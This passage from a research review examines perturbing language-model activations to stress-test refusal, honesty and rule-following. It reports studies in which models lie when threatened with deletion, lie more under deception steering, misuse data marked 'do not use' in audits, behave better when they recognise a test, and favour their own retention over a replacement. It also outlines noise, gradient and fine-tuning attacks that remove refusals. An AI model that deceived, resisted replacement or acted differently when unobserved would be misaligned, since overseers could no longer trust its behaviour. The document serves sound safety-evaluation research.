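| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear difference between steering and the random control. It complied with 16 of 60 requests under steering and 8 under the control. The 16 included all 8 from the control, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The optimized attack showed no clear difference for any of the four models. None of the four came close to the dissociated models.

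Steering Llama-3-8B away from refusal raised its compliance to only 8%, whereas Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in the same model by ablating one direction. These results are compatible because a model's refusals can depend on one direction and still withstand a small change along it. Steering made a 6% change at one layer, while ablation removed everything along the refusal direction at every layer.

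### Random noise on 12 models

Gu and colleagues obtained much higher failure rates from ordinary models by adding noise equal in magnitude to the activation. Their 12 models included three base models, which have no chat or safety training, and the "instruct" version of each, which has that training. Four others were DeepSeek-R1 distillations, smaller models that learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger one. The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer without noise, with noise at the most vulnerable layer, and with noise at any layer that worked.

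| Model | No noise | Best layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 46% | 59% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41% | 53% | 97% |
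| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43% | 66% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7% | 43% | 93% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that prompt tests overestimate the benefit of safety training, because the attack brings the instruct models much closer to their base versions. That result depends on how the attack is scored. The gap between the Qwen models shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 if success at any layer counts, but grows to 20 if only the best layer counts. The Llama gaps also shrink much less at the best layer, and any-layer success rates above 90% leave little room for a gap.

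The results also depend on the choice of noise. Across three random seeds, the best-layer rate for Llama-3.1-8B instruct rose from 42% to 65%, while the base model's fell from 66% to 55%. The instruct model therefore looked much safer than the base model with the first seed, which the researchers used for their main results, but less safe with the third. Any-layer rates varied less, from 92% to 98% for the instruct model and from 98% to 99% for the base model.

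Replacing the noise with a gradient aimed at a harmful answer raised the best-layer rate from 41% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B instruct and from 45% to 74% for Qwen-2.5-7B instruct. The perturbations were similar in size, so their direction mattered even at this strength. For the Llama base model, the gradient did slightly worse than noise.

The researchers also found that the most vulnerable layer differed between base and instruct models, and that it moved after they trained models to keep refusing under noise. In Qwen-2.5-7B instruct, it moved from layer 14 to layer 19. But layer 19 had already been the most vulnerable in an earlier test of the same model, before this training and with different prompts, so the move may reflect the choice of prompts. The training reduced the attack's average success rate around the most vulnerable layer from 29% to 9% in this model and from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B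 instruct.

### Perturbing activations compared with changing weights

Someone who can alter a model's activations can usually also retrain it, and retraining may be the more serious threat. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attack in *TAMPERBENCH* on 21 open models, including five with special defenses. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a damaged model is less useful to an attacker.

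Six kinds of harmful fine-tuning reached average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. The one attack on internal representations optimized 20 artificial tokens, which are vectors that enter the first layer as words do but need not match any real word. It had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The comparison gave fine-tuning an advantage. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model and kept the best, but used only one configuration of the representation attack because each run took seven to eight times as much computation. That attack also did not alter the middle layers, where Jiang and colleagues found their models most vulnerable. The benchmark shows that harmful fine-tuning reliably removes refusals from open models, but it did not test how a well-tuned attack on middle layers would compare.

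A model that withstands small perturbations is not necessarily hard to retrain. Llama-3-8B-RR, whose defense disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, complied with no requests in the audit by Jiang and colleagues. But in TamperBench, Llama-3-8B with this defense refused only about one in ten harmful requests after malicious tampering, about the same as the undefended model. Models trained against latent attacks or against removal of the refusal direction did no better.

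### Evidence about ordinary models

Estimating how common such weaknesses are requires testing released models, and four are too few. Even if half of all released models were strongly dissociated, a random sample of four would include none about 6% of the time.

Including the three original models in the construction experiment, which are also ordinary models, seven models had safety training. Five of them complied with at most 3% of harmful requests without intervention, and the optimized attack raised none of these above 9%. The other two, both from the Qwen family, complied with 13% and 15% without intervention, and the attack raised them to 48% and 23%. In this small group, the models that broke most easily under small perturbations were also the ones that had complied most often with prompts alone. The perturbations did reveal a difference between the two Qwen models, which had looked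 about equally safe when tested only with prompts.

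## Can internal perturbations measure how firmly a model holds to honesty and rules?

An evaluator can usually recognize a refusal by reading the answer. To recognize a lie, the evaluator also has to know what the model believes, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Perturbing the model makes this harder. Suppose a model normally says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but answers "Sydney" when its activations are perturbed. The perturbation may have made the model less honest by making it willing to state a falsehood, or it may have changed what the model believes or damaged its ability to recall the answer, neither of which is a loss of honesty.

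### Belief and assertion in the MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone else to accept as true. An answer counts as a language model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one. This definition avoids the question of whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

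Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, the model answers a neutral prompt about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two indirect questions. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the fact, and a program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief inferred from the other answers. If the model avoids a clear statement, the benchmark records an evasion. If its neutral answers conflict, the benchmark records no belief, and the example cannot count as a lie.

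Without perturbation, ten leading models from early 2025 lied on 27% to 63% of the examples. To check that these were lies, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of the pressured situation and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more, so a test of knowledge can't replace a test of honesty.

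The benchmark's headline score can mislead in perturbation studies. It equals 1 minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. Suppose a model is honest on 40 of 100 examples, lies on 45, and evades or has no belief on 15, for a score of 55%. A perturbation that turned 30 of the lies into vague or inconsistent answers would raise the score to 85% without adding any honest answers. Evaluators should therefore report the results for every category.

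### Telling a lie from a changed belief

An evaluator can ask the neutral questions again under the same perturbation. In the example of Australia's capital, the answers would suggest different explanations:

| Neutral answers under the perturbation | Answer in the test scenario | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" every time | "Canberra" | The model is still honest |
| "Canberra" every time | "Sydney" | The model is willing to state a falsehood |
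| "Sydney" every time | "Sydney" | Its belief changed, or it now lies everywhere |
| A different city each time | "Sydney" | It has lost the ability to answer |

Consistent answers of "Sydney" are ambiguous because the benchmark's method assumes that the model answers neutral questions honestly, and a perturbation toward dishonesty could make it lie even when it has no reason to. One solution is to give the model a task that depends on the fact without asking for it, such as planning a visit to Australia's parliament. If the model sends the visitor to Canberra, it still has the right answer. The evaluator can also perturb the model only while it writes its statement, then remove the perturbation and ask whether the statement was true. If the model admits that the statement was false, it has the right answer afterwards, but it may not have had access to that answer during the perturbation.

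Testing capability under the same perturbation helps to detect more general damage. If the model also fails at arithmetic, reading comprehension and recall of unrelated facts, its false answers are poor evidence about its honesty. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evaluator can also check whether the reasoning states the right answer and then gives a motive for hiding it, which would be good evidence of a lie. The absence of such a motive is weaker evidence of honesty, because written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

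### Pushing a model toward deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closest to an honesty stress test. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct system prompts that described a situation and stated a true fact, followed by a user's question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others gave it only an incentive to deceive. Luikham computed one steering vector from each kind of prompt and added it at layers 19 to 32. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication, meaning false claims, and for omission.

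| Prompts | Type of deception | No push | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Missing knowledge cannot explain these large changes, because the system prompt contained the fact. But the push might have made the model ignore the system prompt and invent an answer, which would be a failure of reading rather than honesty. The scores cannot separate these explanations because they compare each answer with the supplied fact, not with a belief elicited under the same push. The scoring model also sometimes penalized answers for omitting details that the user had not needed.

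Luikham's main results include random controls for the opposite push, away from deception. He took the answers that scored at least 50 for fabrication without a push and checked how many fell below 50 with one. The vector from instructed deception brought 97% of them below 50, the vector from incentives 86%, and random directions 35% on average. Some of the 35% may be ordinary variation, because he had selected answers that were fabricated once, and the model might have answered honestly on a second attempt without a push. The direction clearly mattered for stopping fabrication, but these controls don't measure how often a random push of the same strength would start it, a rate needed for a stress test.

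*Rift* (2026) shows how easily a careless criterion can make a method appear to work. It tested a vector equal to the average difference between a model's activations when lying and when answering honestly. Adding the vector removed the correct word from the answer to all eight test questions, but the replacements were implausible, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. When success required a specific, plausible false answer, the vector succeeded on none of the eight at any layer or strength. Adding it at moderate strength made the model say it was unsure, and subtracting it from a lying model's activations never restored the correct answer.

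The same vector detected lies well, with an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Luikham found a similar gap between detection and control. When the model had only an incentive to deceive, probes at the last token of the prompt were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet vectors computed at that token steered the model best.

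The "dishonesty" direction that Zolfaghari tested came from comparing models trained on right answers with models trained on wrong ones. In a pilot, pushes of one fixed strength had negligible or inconsistent effects, including no effect in two of seven runs, so the main experiment scaled the pushes to each model's activations. These larger pushes made the text repetitive. Even without that problem, it would be hard to call this direction honesty, because training on wrong answers may change what a model represents as true, and the experiment did not establish that the models still encoded the right answers.

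Two more of Zolfaghari's tests give reasons for doubt. A probe distinguished the two kinds of model almost perfectly on the original questions, but its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded. A direction for honesty should not depend on the wording. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of control models on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. Probes also separated these almost perfectly, so near-perfect separation between two trained models is weak evidence that they differ in honesty.

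### Models that reason their way to a lie

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on simple facts about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. One system prompt threatened to delete the model if it told the truth, which made it lie at least 60% of the time in every subject. The researchers compared activations under this prompt and a neutral one, and used the main direction of difference as a steering vector. They then added the vector at layers 39 to 55 under a third prompt, which made no threat but told the model that it could always choose to lie or be honest. The share of lies rose from 0% to 40%, while 8% of answers broke the required format.

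In one example, the model was asked whether Nestlé is headquartered in Mexico. Its reasoning included the correct location, Switzerland, but interpreted the mention of lying as a hint that the user wanted a lie, and ended with a false "Yes". The push had clearly not erased the fact, but it may have changed the model's view of what the user wanted. Under the definition Ren and colleagues use, a false answer the user asked for is not a lie to that user, because the model does not expect the user to believe it. In other cases, the reasoning settled on an honest answer but the final answer was false, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed the failure.

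Two more comparisons would make the 40% figure easier to interpret. The main results compare the push with no push, so they do not show what a random push of the same length would do. The required answers were also only "Yes" or "No", so separate results for each correct answer would show whether the push simply favored one word.

Wang and colleagues also tested longer answers, using prompts that gave the model a role and a secret misdeed. For example, the model might play an AI prison guard that smuggles contraband and be asked how inmates get drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average lying score was 0.70 without a push, 0.83 with a push toward dishonesty and 0.59 with a push toward honesty. The high starting score left limited room to measure how easily the model could become dishonest.

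### Broad misalignment and persona directions

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect without changing the target model's weights. They ran coding requests through Qwen3.5-27B and a version of it trained on insecure code, then added the average difference between the two models' activations to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and began its answer.

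On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers. The version trained on insecure code answered 20% of the requests this way, and the steered model 23%. On a second set, HEx-PHI, the rates were 0%, 29% and 35%. Vectors built from training on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause. Five other models showed effects in the same direction.

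A separate test shows why evaluators need to try several perturbation strengths. The rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and 0% at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the 0% rate does not mean the model had become safe again. An evaluator who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would have missed the rise in harmful answers between them.

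Cao and colleagues use two benchmarks that both measure compliance with harmful requests, though they describe the effect as broad misalignment. A model can become more willing to explain a crime without becoming more willing to lie. Research on persona directions, which represent character traits, suggests that one kind of bad behavior can change without another changing.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, each active on relatively few inputs. They looked for features that were more active when the model answered personality questions as a manipulative character than as a kind one, and strengthened three of them. They then asked the model to rate its choices in 12 short scenarios from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse behavior.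 The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, but the two items about deception, including one about concealing a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1.

Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms, perhaps because safety training has specifically targeted deception, but their evidence is limited. They also used a game in which the model could lie to another player for gain. Its answers did not change even when a system prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may be unable to detect a change in honesty. The two scenario items are more informative because they can respond to a change in character. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the average across all 12 items was 4.83, which is only possible if every item scored at least 3. However, two ratings of hypothetical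 choices are a weak test of lying.

The study also found that a feature's label can be misleading. The researchers chose three other features by searching for words such as "narcissistic". Strengthening them changed how the model described itself on a personality questionnaire, but not its choices in the scenarios. Researchers who test a persona only by asking a model about its character could therefore mistake a change in self-description for a change in behavior.

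### Pushing a model toward honesty

Several groups have tried to make models more honest, with mixed results. The strongest effects come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered under two system prompts that differed only in whether they told it to report the mistake truthfully or deflect the question. The researchers then trained a probe to tell the two sets of answers apart and used its weights as the direction.

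Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, their two main methods change only activations on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary. Let ρ be an activation's position along the honesty direction, m the boundary and s a target position well inside the honest range. When ρ is below m, the methods move the activation toward honesty by

Target method: s − ρ

Mirror method: 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2, s = 5 and α = 1, an activation at 1 moves by 4 under the target method and by 2 under the mirror method. An activation at 1.9, just below the boundary, moves by 3.1 under the target method but only 0.2 under the mirror method.

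| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of Among Us won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK score after training on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the game Among Us, impostors have to lie to the other players, called crewmates. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors. Crewmates won more often, which suggests that the impostors lied less well or less often, but impostors would also lose more games if they played badly. Bad play could explain some of the target method's gains because that method reduced Llama's general abilities. Many activations from ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary, and the target method moved them a long way. The mirror method preserved the model's abilities better, so its smaller gains are probably the more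 reliable measure of the honesty direction's effect.

The same direction helped expose behaviors that developers had trained models to adopt and hide. On the AuditBench tests, an automated investigator using either method found about 80% to 90% of the hidden behaviors, compared with about 40% for the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. The steering vector came from the original Llama and still worked on these models, which suggests that the additional training had left the honesty direction largely in place.

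Other groups found much weaker effects. According to Herbster and colleagues, an earlier honesty-steering attempt cut dishonesty on MASK by only 15%, against about 60% for their target method, and the Among Us researchers reported that steering had no effect. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the quality of the examples used to build the direction and to the choice of layer. In their tests, honesty peaked when they steered around layer 26 of 80.

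Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found further evidence that the effect of steering depends on which layers are steered. They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Steering a single layer lowered honesty on the MASK benchmark from 27.0% to 24.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 20.9% in Qwen-2.5-14B. Spreading the steering across layers, with the most weight near the middle, raised it to 33.9% and 30.1%. In two models, they held the total strength constant and found that this bell-shaped distribution also did better than an even or random one.

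Spreading the push across layers isn't always better, however. In Mistral-7B, honesty was 18.9% without steering, 32.9% with the bell-shaped distribution and 40.7% with a single layer. Góral and colleagues also tuned their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and included that quarter in the reported scores, which may slightly exaggerate the gains. Their random comparison varied where they applied the honesty vectors but not the direction of the push, so it does not show that the effect was specific to honesty.

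Timing may matter too. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied when reasoning models commit to deceiving. They put four models in five situations where deception would help them, such as selling a car with hidden defects, but never asked them to deceive. At selected points in the reasoning, they generated 50 continuations from the text so far and measured the share that ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment if it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive answers contained such a sentence, which came on average around 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

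The researchers then steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B toward honesty just before these commitments, using activations from a small set of attention heads. Steering for only the first 50 tokens reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. Merrill and Srivastava expect longer steering to reduce it further, because the model could return to deception once the steering ended. In a related experiment, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from an honest continuation. This made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in situations they had not used to choose the heads, while replacing the outputs of random heads mostly had an effect below 15%. The model could still have deceived using different wording.

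Like other tests that do not check what a model believes, their method of labeling deception can mistake an error for a lie. In a maze game, it counted any move that was not on a shortest route as deceptive, which would include honest navigation errors. Their results are still useful for designing a stress test. An evaluator could push a model toward dishonesty before, during and after it commits to a choice, to see whether it is easier to sway before it has decided.

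### Why improving honesty does not measure how easily it breaks

Experiments that push a model toward honesty usually start from different activations than experiments that push it toward lying, so a modest push that makes a model much more honest doesn't imply that an equal push in the opposite direction would make it much less honest. In the linear example, the model answers honestly when a score is above zero, and the weight vector has length 0.5. A pressure prompt might make the model lie by lowering the score to −0.5, and a push of length 1 would then be enough to reach the boundary. On an ordinary question the score might be 3, and making the model lie would take a push of length 6. The distance measured under pressure therefore doesn't measure the model's margin on ordinary questions.

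Real models are not linear, so reversing a vector may not reverse its effect. Berg and Lulla found that strengthening their manipulative features raised the model's rate of endorsing harm from 20% to 48% in moral dilemmas where the harm achieved little. Weakening the features also raised the rate, to 40%. The smallest perturbation that makes a model lie may also point in a direction unrelated to the honesty vector.

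Studies that improve honesty choose the layer and steering strength that give the best results while keeping the text coherent, whereas a stress test looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure. A higher average MASK score doesn't rule out a small perturbation that makes the model lie about one important subject. A model that resists honesty steering could keep lying under pressure yet be hard to push into lying elsewhere.

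### Rules other than refusal

Luikham's experiment also tests rule-following, because some of his system prompts explicitly told the model to be honest. Judging by the average scores, the push overrode that instruction in most cases. But he built the stronger vector partly from prompts that told the model to deceive, so adding it may have had much the same effect as adding an instruction to deceive. In that case, the model might still have been following instructions, but not the ones in its prompt.

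Honesty and obedience can also conflict. In the scenarios used by Herbster and colleagues, the system prompt told the model to deflect questions about its mistakes, so steering that succeeded in making it honest also made it disobey. An honest impostor in Among Us similarly fails at its assigned role. An evaluator who measured only obedience to the system prompt would count both results as failures, so evaluators have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

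None of these studies tests the instruction hierarchy, the principle that a model should follow its developer's or operator's rules when a user's request conflicts with them. An evaluator could start with rules that have no moral content, such as replying only in French or keeping a code word secret. As with honesty, the evaluator would check that the perturbed model can still state the rule and can still write French when the user asks for it. If it can do both but answers in English when the user objects to the rule, the perturbation has probably changed its willingness to follow the rule.

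### What a sound honesty test would report

None of these studies measured the smallest perturbation that makes a model lie, under a fixed budget and with random controls of the same length. To measure this, an evaluator could first choose facts that the model states consistently under neutral questioning, and scenarios in which it normally tells the truth about them. The true answers would include both "yes" and "no". The evaluator would then build or search for a perturbation using one set of facts and apply it unchanged to another.

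The evaluator would then increase the perturbation's strength in small steps and repeat every measurement at each step. The invented results below show how the measurements work together. A false statement counts as a lie here only if it contradicts a belief the model still holds under the same perturbation.

| Length of push, relative to the activation | Lies | Evasions | Beliefs changed or lost | Lies under random pushes | Ordinary tasks completed |
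|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| 3% | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% | 90% |
| 6% | 31% | 8% | 3% | 3% | 88% |
| 24% | 22% | 15% | 48% | 20% | 51% |

With a 6% push, the model lies far more often than under random pushes, while its beliefs and abilities stay nearly intact. This would be good evidence of a specific weakness in its honesty. With a 24% push, the model loses many of its beliefs and much of its ability, and random pushes cause almost as many lies, so the result is weak evidence about its honesty. A test that reported only the share of false answers could make the 24% push look like the more successful attack.

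The evaluator would also need to report the layers and token positions, the range across several random directions, and how much effort went into the search. The 6% figure would be only an upper limit on the distance to dishonesty. People should also check a sample of the automated judgments about belief and lying. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples, their automated process agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. With errors that common, a rise in lying from 2% to 31% would be convincing if random pushes caused no similar change, but a rise from 2% to 4% would not.

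## Does good behavior survive when a model's sense of being tested is suppressed?

Even a carefully controlled honesty test can mislead if the model tells the truth only because it recognizes the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model may express it, for example by writing in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, or it may recognize a test without mentioning it. To find out how much good behavior depends on this awareness, an evaluator can look for a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", steer the activations the opposite way, and check whether behavior gets worse.

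Unlike in a latent adversarial attack, the evaluator chooses the direction in advance based on what it seems to represent, so the result tests one hypothesis about why the model behaves well. A model that passes could still fail when perturbed in another direction. The evaluator also has to confirm that the perturbation worked, because good behavior from a model that still recognizes the test doesn't show how it would act if it didn't.

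### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes the experiment in detail. The main test used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has been leaking company material and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. The unmodified model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

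Anthropic then pushed against 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One of these was the final activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the final activation for "The following is a real scenario".

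All 14 pushes on the model's activations made it talk less about being tested. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, though most rates were zero or between 1% and 5%. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* mentions the 8% figure but not the experiment's controls, which affect how much can be concluded from it.

As a control, Anthropic pushed against ten random features from the same autoencoder, using vectors of the same length as for the chosen features. This reduced talk of testing less than pushing against the chosen features did, and it caused no misbehavior. If random features caused misbehavior in even 1% of scenarios on average, ten of them would have produced about ten cases. Random features are also a stricter control than random noise, because an autoencoder's features tend to be directions the model uses for something.

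But the control matched the lengths of only the ten autoencoder vectors. Anthropic multiplied the four vectors from prompt pairs by a single constant, so their lengths varied and may not have matched those of the random features. It also chose the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that did not garble the text. The 8% to 9% rate is the highest of 14 results under those settings, and is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it simply failed to notice a test.

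The effect also depended heavily on the scenarios.

| Test | Mentions being tested, no push | Misbehaves, no push | Misbehaves, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the sabotage test, the increase in misbehavior was one or a few prompts out of 50. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, so recognizing tests probably explains only part of the improvement. A snapshot from partway through Sonnet 4.5's training was more sensitive to the same perturbations, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

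Anthropic also tried the pushes in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model played the user and the environment. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. In one audit, the audited model trained a system on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules. But the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

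To see whether the features matter without perturbing the model, Anthropic checked whether their activity predicted misbehavior in 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that did not mention testing, the activity predicted misbehavior only weakly. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness, but points out that this could happen without the model scheming, since recognizing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

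### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on newer models. In Mythos Preview, suppression especially increased cooperation with misuse, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic built three vectors the same way as for Mythos Preview, and deception rose more than in earlier models. These comparisons are rough, because the same method produces a different vector in each model.

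Anthropic has also begun using such vectors to measure a model's activations without changing them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, describes a lighter assessment in which Anthropic read activations along three directions and asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both measures distinguished fully simulated audits from real coding sessions. The activations did not distinguish real sessions from audits that Anthropic had built out of them, but the model's ratings did to some extent. Sonnet 5 mentioned testing in about 6% of audit transcripts, more often than earlier models did. Anthropic describes the effects of evaluation awareness on behavior as modest so far.

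How often a model mentions testing is an unreliable measure of how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, yet the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expects this trend to continue, partly because recognizing a test will become so automatic that models no longer need to reason about it. If a model mentions testing less after researchers perturb its activations, that is therefore only weak evidence that the perturbation removed its awareness of being tested.

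### Models with a known reaction to tests

Nobody knows how Claude would have behaved if it had believed a scenario was real. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to react to tests in a way they could measure. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes the project as similar to Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5.

The model was trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations and to leave them out in deployment. It also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. The researchers built a steering vector from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as talking to "a real user" versus "an AI evaluator". They computed the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit. Using it to steer the model toward treating the situation as deployment made the model use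 fewer type hints during evaluations.

The result shows that suppressing a model's sense of being tested can reveal how it behaves outside tests, at least when the behavior depends on one clear belief. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers deliberately taught the model to link them with tests. When a model behaves ethically partly because it suspects a test, its behavior may not depend so clearly on a single belief.

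Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied the same 16-pair recipe to ordinary open models. Pushing toward "evaluation" made three of the four models they steered talk more about being tested. In two of these, both Olmo models, the largest increases were about 0.7 and 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing toward "deployment" did not reliably make the models mention it less, but there was little to reduce, since at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness without a push. At some steering strengths, one model returned empty answers, which an evaluator could easily mistake for successful suppression.

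Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. This let them track awareness that the model no longer expressed in words. They then tried three ways to remove that awareness. They added text to the system prompt describing the interaction as deployment, added text stating that it was not an evaluation, or steered the model's activations along the 16-pair vector at six layers. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

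| Test set | No intervention | "Deployment" prompt | "Not an evaluation" prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench (test-like cues) | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

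The "not an evaluation" prompt beat or roughly matched the vector on all 14 test sets compared, while the "deployment" prompt did worse than the vector on every one. Donnelly and colleagues note that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the two prompts do not mean the same thing.

The better prompt may have appeared to work because it told the model directly that the condition for writing the symbol did not apply. The model had learned a rule about when to write the symbol, and it could have followed that rule without changing its view of the situation. A model that adjusts its behavior for strategic reasons might not believe the prompt. The vector's weak effect on exam questions suggests that modest steering may not outweigh the test cues in a prompt full of obvious ones.

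The same study shows how hard it is to check whether suppression worked. The 16-pair vector was the best of those tried for steering, but activations read along it just before the model began to reason predicted the symbol no better than chance (median AUC 0.485 over four test sets). The best prediction method of any kind reached 0.717. An evaluator who used the same vector to suppress awareness and to measure it could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

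### When suppression changes nothing

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used suppression to check their own benchmark. They asked a model whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better scores. The model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the current system when it played that system but replacing it when it played the replacement, although the scores were the same both times.

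If models hide this bias when they suspect a test, suppressing that suspicion should make the bias appear more often. Migliarini and colleagues tried this in two models, following Hua's method, and found no increase.

| Model | No push | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

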